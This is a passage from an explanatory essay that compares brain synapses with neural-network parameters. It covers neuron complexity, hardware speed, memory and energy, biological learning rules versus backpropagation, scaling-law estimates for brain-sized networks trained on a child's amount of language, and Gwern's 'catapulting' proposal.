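The university's announcement, AlphaGalileo's *The Secret of Human Intelligence May Lie in the Power*, presents the result as a possible explanation for human intelligence and describes human neurons as more complex than those of "other mammals", though rats were the only other mammals in the study. More complex neurons could help explain why people, with only about twice as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees, are so much more capable, but we would need measurements from chimpanzees to know. The researchers hope to study other primates (Dolan, 2026, *The secret to human cognition might lie in the complex computing power*).

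### Hard to imitate and useful for thought

A process can be very hard to imitate without doing much useful computation. Predicting the position of every bubble in a kettle would take an enormous network, even though the kettle only heats water. Similarly, some of what makes a neuron hard to imitate may be irrelevant to thinking.

The random inputs in these studies may also exaggerate the problem. In *Global and Multiplexed Dendritic Computations under In Vivo-like Conditions*, Ujfalussy, Makara and colleagues (2018) gave a simulated neuron inputs designed to reproduce activity recorded in living animals. A model that added up the inputs and applied one non-linear function predicted the voltage at the cell body with over 90 percent accuracy. Versions of the neuron with stronger or weaker NMDA receptors behaved very differently in a simple laboratory-style test, but almost identically with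 the lifelike inputs. The model predicted only the voltage below the firing threshold, which is easier than predicting the exact time of each pulse. Whether the remaining error matters depends on how much the brain relies on exact timing.

Real neurons may also do things that the simulations leave out. The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay told Quanta Magazine that the 2021 study compares one model with another, because nobody can yet record all the inputs and outputs of a real neuron. The upper bound of 5,329 parameters therefore applies to the simulated neuron, and a real one might need more.

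Training a neuron to do a task is a better test of whether its complexity is useful. *What can a neuron compute*, a June 2026 preprint, does this with a detailed simulation of a rat neuron. The researchers first trained an artificial network to imitate the neuron. They then used the network to work out how changing each synapse's strength or position would affect the neuron's errors, and adjusted the synapses to reduce them. The trained neuron was much better than simple model neurons at classifying images and sounds. It also solved XOR and 10-bit parity (telling whether an odd number of ten inputs are on). Removing the dendrites' non-linear mechanisms made it perform much worse.

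The parity result shows that one neuron can compute more than a single artificial unit can, but it doesn't show that a neuron is equivalent to 1,000 units. A network with ten hidden units can solve the same problem. The first unit fires if at least one input is on, the second if at least two are on, and so on. The output alternately adds and subtracts the units, starting by adding the first, which gives 1 if an odd number of inputs are on and 0 if an even number are. This network needs only about 120 parameters, while a pyramidal neuron has thousands of synapses. The training method also uses information that a real neuron may not have, so the preprint shows what a neuron's structure allows but not what neurons learn to do in a brain.

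### Four values for the exchange rate

The table shows how the exchange rate k changes with how much we think a neuron computes. It uses the estimate of 1.4 × 10¹⁴ synapses in the human neocortex and assumes that the size of an imitating network is proportional to the number of synapses.

| What a neuron is worth | k | Parameters for the neocortex |
|---|---|---|
| One unit, with one parameter per synapse | 1 | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ |
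| Only the storage in its synapses (4.7 bits each, in 4-bit parameters) | 1.2 | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| The smallest imitating network | 4 | 6 × 10¹⁴ |
| The 2021 network of about 1,000 units | 7,800 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ |

The first two values are close because a unit has one parameter for each incoming connection. The value for the smallest imitating network is only four times higher, so even a fairly faithful copy of the simulated neuron's behavior doesn't require thousands of parameters per synapse. The value of 7,800 is mostly due to an inefficient way of imitating a neuron.

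Even if each neuron did as much computation as 1,000 units, a network might not need 1,000 units' worth of parameters for each one. Neurons of the same type have similar receptors and ion channels. A program could store one description of how these work, reuse it for every neuron of that type, and store only the shape and synapses of each neuron separately. Complex dendrites would then add more to the computation than to the number of parameters. This would save fewer parameters if learning also changes how each dendrite combines its inputs.

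Segev told Quanta Magazine that AI developers should replace their simple units with deeper, more neuron-like ones. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador called it an open question whether this would help. In *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026) tested the idea on networks that predict the next character in Wikipedia text. They kept the total number of parameters fixed and varied how many went into each neuron. The best networks had neurons of intermediate complexity. When they quadrupled the number of parameters, the best design went from 512 neurons with 15 memory values each to 1,024 neurons with 25 each.

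Complex units can therefore be worth using, but the parameters inside them still count toward the size of the network. The study mainly tested one unusual kind of network, so it doesn't show that neuron-like units would make a large language model smaller.

### Speed

A neuron can fire at most about a thousand times per second, while a chip can perform a billion or more steps per second, about a million times as many. A chip therefore doesn't need a separate circuit for each neuron, because one processor can calculate the outputs of thousands of units in turn before a neuron could fire twice.

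This lets a small amount of processing hardware replace many slow neurons, but it doesn't by itself reduce the number of parameters, because the chip still has to store a separate strength for every connection that differs from the others.

Speed can reduce the number of parameters a network needs when a task repeats the same calculation, because the network can reuse them, as an image network does when it applies one filter across a whole picture. A fast network can also take more steps to solve a problem. If each neuron takes a millisecond, a signal can pass through at most about 500 neurons in a row in half a second, while a chip has time for 500 million steps. A small network could therefore try possible solutions one after another where a brain has to consider many at once. But extra steps can't recover facts that the network had no room to store.

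### Memory

Each synapse in a brain stores its strength where the brain uses it. A chip usually has to fetch parameters from separate memory. According to *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025), Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 50 megabytes of fast memory close to its processors and 80 gigabytes of slower memory, which can deliver up to 3.3 terabytes per second. If a model has 10 gigabytes of parameters and uses all of them for every token, moving them takes at least 3 milliseconds per token. The processors may spend much of that time waiting.

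Operators handle requests from many users together, so that the chip fetches each parameter once and uses it for all of them. This is more efficient but can delay each answer. It is also little help to a robot that has to respond to one stream of events.

Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each, which would fill 18 of these chips. The human cortex stores an estimated 88 terabytes at 4.7 bits per synapse, which would fill 1,100. A chip's speed can make up for having fewer processors than the brain has neurons, but it can't make up for a lack of memory if the task requires that much.

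### Energy and low firing rates

The brain uses about 20 watts. If each of the 18 chips that hold K3 draws 500 watts, together they use 9,000 watts, or 450 times as much. But the chips can serve many people at once. Olin-Ammentorp calculates that a person speaking 200 words per minute uses about 6 joules of brain energy per word, and that 12 language models running on recent Nvidia chips used less per word. The brain's 6 joules include everything else it does while someone speaks, and the models' efficiency depends on processing many requests at once.

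People have a clearer energy advantage in learning. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that 25 years of human life take about as much energy as training a model with 10 billion parameters, a tiny model compared with K3. At 100 watts for the whole body, those 25 years take about 22 megawatt-hours.

Power use may help explain why brains have so many neurons, though it doesn't show how many parameters intelligence needs. Each pulse uses energy, and Olin-Ammentorp gives an average firing rate of only 0.7 pulses per second. At that rate, a neuron with 6,000 synapses receives about 4,200 signals per second but fires only once every 1.4 seconds. Brains may have evolved to spread the work over many neurons that rarely fire, where an engineer could use fewer units and keep them busier. Low firing rates also reduce the computation needed to run a brain-like network, if the hardware can skip inactive units, but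 the inactive neurons still count toward capacity, as K3's idle experts do.

### Noise

The same signal can have a different effect each time it arrives at a synapse, whereas a digital chip can repeat a calculation exactly. If the brain uses several synapses to carry one signal reliably, a single parameter could replace them, and k would be less than 1. Averaging n independent signals reduces random error by a factor of √n, so making a signal ten times more precise this way takes 100 synapses.

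Nobody knows how many of the brain's synapses exist mainly to reduce noise. Copies that share a source of error reduce noise less than the formula predicts. Some of the noise may be useful, for example by helping neurons represent uncertainty or explore several possible answers. An artificial network that needed this randomness could generate it with a few lines of code, without adding a noisy parameter for every synapse.

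## How brains learn, how networks learn, and what that does to the comparison

Learning changes synapses in brains and parameters in artificial networks, but by different rules. If one rule stores knowledge more compactly or needs less experience, a brain's synapse count is a poor guide to how many parameters a network needs, even if a neuron computes no more than an artificial unit.

### Backpropagation step by step

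Developers train nearly all modern networks with backpropagation, which works out how much each parameter contributed to an error. One round has four steps:

1. The network processes an example layer by layer, and the computer stores every unit's output.
2. The loss measures how far the network's answer is from the correct one.
3. Working backward from the last layer, the computer calculates an error signal for each unit, which is how fast the loss would rise if the unit's total input rose slightly.
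4. The computer shifts each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

The last two steps use these formulas:

eᵢ = f′(zᵢ) × (w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + …)

Δwⱼ = −η × xᵢ × eⱼ

Unit i sends its output xᵢ to units 1, 2, … through connections of strength w₁, w₂, …, and those units have error signals e₁, e₂, …. The slope of unit i's function at its current input zᵢ is f′(zᵢ), and the learning rate η sets the size of each step. Suppose unit i has connections of strength 2 and −1 to two units whose error signals are 0.3 and 0.1, respectively. If the slope is 1, unit i's error signal is 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.5. If its output is 0.8 and the learning rate is 0.1, the connection of strength 2 changes by −0.1 × 0.8 × 0.3 = −0.024.

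The backward pass takes only about twice as much computation as the forward pass, however large the network is. Testing each parameter's effect separately would take a trillion forward passes for a network with a trillion parameters.

### Why brains probably can't do this

Neuroscientists doubt that brains run this procedure exactly, partly because it sends error signals backward through the same connection strengths that carried the original signals forward. Synapses carry signals in only one direction, so a brain would need a second set of connections running the other way, and the strength of each would have to keep matching that of its forward counterpart as learning changed it. The cortex has many backward connections between regions, but nobody has found a mechanism that copies strengths so precisely.

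Timing is another obstacle. A computer finishes the forward pass and sends the errors back before moving on to new data. A brain receives new sights and sounds all the time, so its neurons would have to keep error signals separate from ordinary ones. Each update also uses the unit's output from the forward pass, but by the time an error signal reached a neuron, the neuron would be responding to something else. For a long sequence, such as a conversation, the standard method stores the outputs from every moment and works back through all of them.

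These objections rule out a literal copy of backpropagation in the brain, but not a process that reaches similar results in another way.

### Biological alternatives

Some researchers keep the error signals but relax the requirement that backward connections match forward ones. In 2016, Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues sent errors back through fixed random connections. The networks still learned simple tasks, because the forward connections adjusted until the random signals pushed them in a useful direction. The method did much worse than backpropagation on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. In 2019, Mohamed Akrout and colleagues nearly closed that gap by letting the backward connections learn to match the forward ones from local signals. Their method still needs a way to keep error signals separate from ordinary activity.

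Predictive coding deals with that problem by using separate neurons to represent errors. Each layer predicts the activity of a neighboring layer, and the error neurons signal the difference. The network settles into a state with smaller errors, and then each synapse changes according to the activity at its two ends. Under some conditions, these changes are close to those backpropagation would make. But settling takes many steps per example, and the error signals tend to fade in deep networks. A 2025 version trained networks with more than 100 layers, though only on simple image tasks.

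A third family of rules does without detailed errors. In 1949, the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that a connection strengthens when one neuron repeatedly helps to make another fire. In later versions, joint activity leaves a temporary trace at the synapse, and a chemical such as dopamine makes the change permanent if things turn out better than expected:

Δw = η × trace × (reward − expected reward)

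A brain could learn by adjusting its active synapses according to a reward signal that every synapse receives. This method uses only signals that a synapse could plausibly receive. However, the shared signal doesn't distinguish a synapse that helped from one that was merely active at the time. Averaging over many attempts solves this in a small circuit, but the number of attempts needed grows quickly with the number of synapses.

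Gwern (2024) writes in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that every biologically plausible learning rule proposed since Hebb has performed worse than backpropagation or, at best, about as well. Even engineers who build brain-like chips often avoid such rules. Patel, Tanveer and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* how these engineers train networks on ordinary hardware with methods based on backpropagation, then copy the connection strengths to the chip. Some chips, such as Intel's Loihi, can also learn by local rules. The poor record of biologically plausible rules is only weak evidence that brains learn badly, because the brain may use a rule that nobody has thought of.

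### Knowledge per connection

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped popularize backpropagation in the 1980s, has suggested that it may be better than the brain's learning algorithm. In 2023, he estimated that the brain has 100 trillion connections and GPT-4 at most a trillion, yet he thought GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person. Gwern quotes his conclusion that "maybe it's actually got a much better learning algorithm than us". With at most a hundredth of the connections and at least a hundred times the knowledge, GPT-4 would hold at least 10,000 times as much per connection, so the exchange rate k for storing facts would be at most 0.0001 parameters per synapse.

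But the model was also trained on trillions of words, and someone who has met 100 million can't know as many facts, however good the brain's learning rule is. Hinton's comparison shows that backpropagation can store a lot of information in each connection, but it doesn't show that a brain would run out of room if it could read as much as the model. Byrnes estimates that people store at most a thousandth of a bit of learned information per synapse, while the measurements in rats suggest room for 4.7 bits. A brain may use so little of that room simply because it has many synapses and not much information to store.

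### A million synapses per word

Dividing capacity by the amount of language a learner has met shows how differently brains and networks combine the two.

| Learner | Synapses or parameters | Words or tokens | Synapses or parameters per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child aged 13 | 140 trillion | 100 million | 1.4 million |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.05 |
| Large model in round numbers | 1 trillion | 10 trillion | 0.1 |

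A child has more than a million synapses for every word heard, while a large model may have ten words of training text for every parameter. The model would then have about ten million times as many words per parameter as the child has per synapse.

The contrast shrinks if we count sensory input. On LeCun's lower figure of 10¹⁴ bytes by the age of four, a child has about one synapse per byte. If we count only the visual signals that reach the cortex, the child has about 2,000 synapses per byte. Hinton observed in 2014 that people have about 10¹⁴ synapses but live for only about 10⁹ seconds, which is 100,000 synapses for each second of life. He argued that the brain must therefore learn mostly from the senses, because no other source provides enough information to adjust so many connections.

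Large networks often do well on new examples even when they have far more adjustable numbers than training examples, though traditional statistics suggests that such systems will memorize the training examples and fail on new ones. In an effect called double descent, errors on new examples fall as a network grows, rise when it is just large enough to memorize its training data, and fall again as it grows further. A network that can barely fit the data has few ways to do so, while a much larger one has many, and training tends to find simpler ones. A brain with a million synapses per word therefore doesn't have to be just memorizing.

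### What a scaling law predicts for a brain-sized network

A scaling law makes it possible to ask what today's methods would do with the brain's combination of capacity and data. In 2022, a DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula:

L = E + A / Nᵃ + B / Dᵇ

L is the loss, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The fitted constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since nobody can predict text perfectly.

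For a network with 10¹⁴ parameters and 100 million words, treating each word as one token, the formula gives:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / 57,500 + 410.7 / 174 = 1.69 + 0.007 + 2.36 = 4.06

The parameter term is almost zero, so the data term makes up nearly all of the avoidable loss. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.94. A loss of 4.06 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 58 equally likely tokens, compared with about 7 for Chinchilla. By the same formula, a network with fewer than 4 million parameters could reach 4.06 with unlimited text.

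Adding parameters can't make up for so little data. When a developer divides a fixed amount of computation optimally between parameters and data, the formula makes the parameter term about 0.82 times as large as the data term. Infinitely many parameters would remove the parameter term, so the data term could grow by a factor of 1.82 without raising the loss. This would cut the data needed by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, but the gap in data between children and large models is at least 10,000-fold.

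This calculation applies the formula far outside the range of the evidence. The models in the study had at most 16 billion parameters and trained on at least 5 billion tokens. The formula also assumes that a network sees each piece of text once. A later refit by the research group Epoch AI changed the constants considerably but gives a similar loss, about 4.3. BabyLM entries have learned much of English grammar from 100 million words, so a model with a high loss can still have learned something.

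People may also be bad at the task that the formula measures. Gwern notes that even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, seems to predict the next token better than humans do, although humans are far more capable, so we can't use people's loss to place them on this curve. But language models that predict text as badly as the formula suggests can't reason through unfamiliar problems, while a 13-year-old can. People get far more ability from 100 million words than language models on this curve do, and a network wouldn't match them just by having as many parameters as the brain has synapses.

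### More capacity to learn than to remember

Developers can often shrink a trained network to a size at which they could not have trained it from scratch. The *'NN sparsity' directory*, a research collection on Gwern's website, describes these networks as having orders of magnitude more parameters than the task needs. Developers can reduce the number by pruning, which deletes the least useful connections, or by distillation, which trains a smaller network to imitate the large one. A common explanation for needing the large network first is that it gives a simple learning procedure more ways to improve, so the procedure is less likely to get stuck.

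Human brains also lose many of their synapses after a peak in childhood. If this resembles pruning, a count of adult synapses slightly understates the capacity that people had when they did most of their learning, and could overstate the capacity they need to retain what they learned. The minimal scale of a skill depends on the learning rule, because a better rule might find the small solution without needing the extra connections first.

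### Getting more from the same text

Since 2022, researchers have found ways for networks to learn more from a fixed amount of text than the formula predicts. The simplest is to repeat the text. In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that training on the same text up to four times worked almost as well as training on new text, but the benefit of further repetition faded and eventually vanished.

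In 2025, Konwoo Kim, Suhas Kotha and colleagues at Stanford asked how good a network a developer could train with 200 million tokens of text and unlimited computation. Repeating the text and enlarging the network eventually made results worse, because the networks memorized the text. The team prevented this with weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step so that only connections that remain useful stay strong. The best setting was 30 times the usual one, and with it results kept improving as the networks grew. The team then averaged the predictions of several separately trained networks (an ensemble) so that their individual mistakes partly canceled out.

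Together, the changes did as well as the team's baseline would have done with 5.2 times as much data, though that figure is an estimate for the limit of very large networks and ensembles. But the team also distilled one ensemble into a network an eighth of its size that kept 83 percent of the benefit. By 2026, researchers who combined these methods needed only about a tenth as much data.

A tenfold saving would make 100 million words as useful as a billion. For a network with 10¹⁴ parameters, that lowers the predicted loss from 4.06 to 2.94. Matching Chinchilla's 1.94 would take about 350 billion tokens, which is still about 350 times as much data as that effective billion. These experiments support using large, heavily regularized networks when data is scarce, which is closer to the brain's combination of network size and data than Chinchilla's is. The networks are still much less data-efficient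 than a child.

### The faster fall in loss since early 2026

Leading developers have also made rapid progress in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argues that modern AI mostly uses intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data.

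OpenAI measured the pretraining loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that it kept out of training. Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, analyzed the results in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens a model is in effect choosing among, fell by about 2 percent a year in the first period and about 14 percent a year in the second.

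If resources grew at a steady rate, a scaling law with fixed constants would predict the opposite. Each tenfold increase in data cuts the data term roughly in half, so each increase lowers the loss by less than the one before. Something other than steady growth must have happened. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training computation instead of dates. Without knowing the computation and number of tokens used for each model, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's models learned more from each token or were just trained with more resources.

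In *gw's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong user gw offers a mundane explanation for the acceleration. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and when it solved the problem, the gains from two years of research and unused computing power arrived at once. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which fits gw's account. He also reports concerns that the small test sample, or a change in how models divide text into tokens, may have distorted the curve, though he doubts that the acceleration is an artifact.

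Models became much more useful during those flat years, largely because of later training stages. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, shares a similar record for Anthropic's models and stresses that pretraining loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. The recent fall in loss is good evidence that the 2022 constants don't describe a fixed limit, but not that developers have closed the data gap with children.

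### Whether total computation is what matters

One view treats the differences in capacity and data as secondary. It holds that ability depends mainly on the total computation that goes into learning:

P = C × T

C is the computation the system performs per second and T is the time it spends learning. A large brain that learns briefly and a small network that trains for a long time could then reach the same level, because both would have searched through a similar number of possible solutions.

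Chinchilla provides some support for this view. It outperformed Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with four times as many parameters, after training on about four times as much text with the same amount of computation. The view also fits the broad pattern that animals and networks with more lifetime computation tend to be more capable. Chinchilla's training took about 6 × 10²³ operations, roughly the 10²⁴ that a human brain performs by age 30 at Carlsmith's rate.

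Yet Chinchilla was far less capable than a typical 30-year-old. The largest version of Llama 3 was trained with about 38 times as much computation as the brain estimate and still made mistakes that few adults would make. Defenders can reply that Carlsmith's range spans a factor of 10,000, but a range that wide makes their theory hard to refute.

The scaling law is a more serious problem. Training a network with 10¹⁴ parameters on one pass through 100 million words takes about 6 × 10²² operations. Training one with 20 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens takes the same amount, but the formula predicts a loss of 2.04 for it, compared with 4.06 for the larger network. With current methods, equal computation can produce very different results depending on how developers divide it between parameters and data.

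Total computation may still help explain how people learn from so few words. By age 13, a brain has performed about 4 × 10¹⁵ operations for each word it has heard, around 10,000 times as many as Chinchilla used per token. Most of those operations supported sight, movement and the child's other activities. But a child can also think about a sentence for a while, remember it later and connect it with other experiences, whereas a network in ordinary pretraining processes it only once.

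### Gwern's proposal for very large networks

Gwern proposes that people generalize so well because their brains have excess capacity. In this account, language models and brains are at opposite ends of a trade-off between two kinds of error. Variance is error from being too sensitive to the particular training examples, and bias is error from a systematic mismatch with the truth. Language models keep variance low by training on enormous amounts of text, while brains keep bias low by using far more connections than they seem to need and learning in very large steps from small, varied and carefully filtered experience.

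The name "catapulting" comes from a known effect of large learning rates. For a single parameter at distance x from its best value, with a loss of ½λx², each training step changes the distance like this:

x → (1 − ηλ) × x

λ is the curvature, or how sharply the loss rises around its lowest point. If ηλ is 3, each step overshoots and doubles the distance, so the loss explodes. In a wide network, however, the explosion itself can reduce the curvature. Once ηλ falls below 2, the steps begin to converge, and the network lands in a flatter region where small changes to its parameters matter less. Researchers first described this in 2020, and Meltzer, Chen and Liu (2025), in *Catapult dynamics and phase transitions in quadratic nets*, studied it in a simpler class of networks. Flat regions often go with better performance on new examples, though researchers disagree about why.

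Gwern expects a brain-sized network trained this way to perform poorly for a long time and then generalize much as people do. The proposal would explain several oddities of human learning. Large steps overwrite old memories, which might be why people forget their early childhood. Some people with extraordinary memories have trouble with abstraction, as if they had stopped at memorizing. Gwern also describes a theory of sleep in which synapses grow during the day and the brain shrinks them every night, much as weight decay shrinks a network's weights.

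These explanations cover facts that Gwern already knew, so they provide little support. The Stanford results are better evidence for part of the idea, because very strong weight decay let larger networks keep improving on a fixed amount of text. But networks of ordinary size can also generalize well with suitable regularization, so extreme size may be unnecessary. Bees, with perhaps a billion synapses, extend what they learn to new pictures after a few dozen rewards, so learning from few examples doesn't always take an enormous network either.

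The puzzle may also be smaller than Gwern's proposal assumes. Gwern mentions narrow comparisons in which networks seem to learn about as efficiently as animals or people, including one with newborn chicks raised in virtual reality. Pretrained language models can also learn to translate an unfamiliar language from a single grammar book. If networks already learn new things efficiently after pretraining, they may lack the good starting point that evolution gives children, rather than more parameters.

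Gwern rates the whole proposal "unlikely" to be correct, a rating that remained after a revision in June 2026. The essay suggests testing it by training networks with trillions of parameters for relatively few steps, with learning rates that repeatedly rise and fall, and then measuring their performance on arithmetic and small images. A full-sized version would be expensive but possible. Training a network with 10¹⁴ parameters on one pass through 100 million words would take only about a tenth of the computation used to train Chinchilla. Memory is the harder requirement, because at the usual 16 bytes per parameter during training, the network would fill the memory of about 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips.
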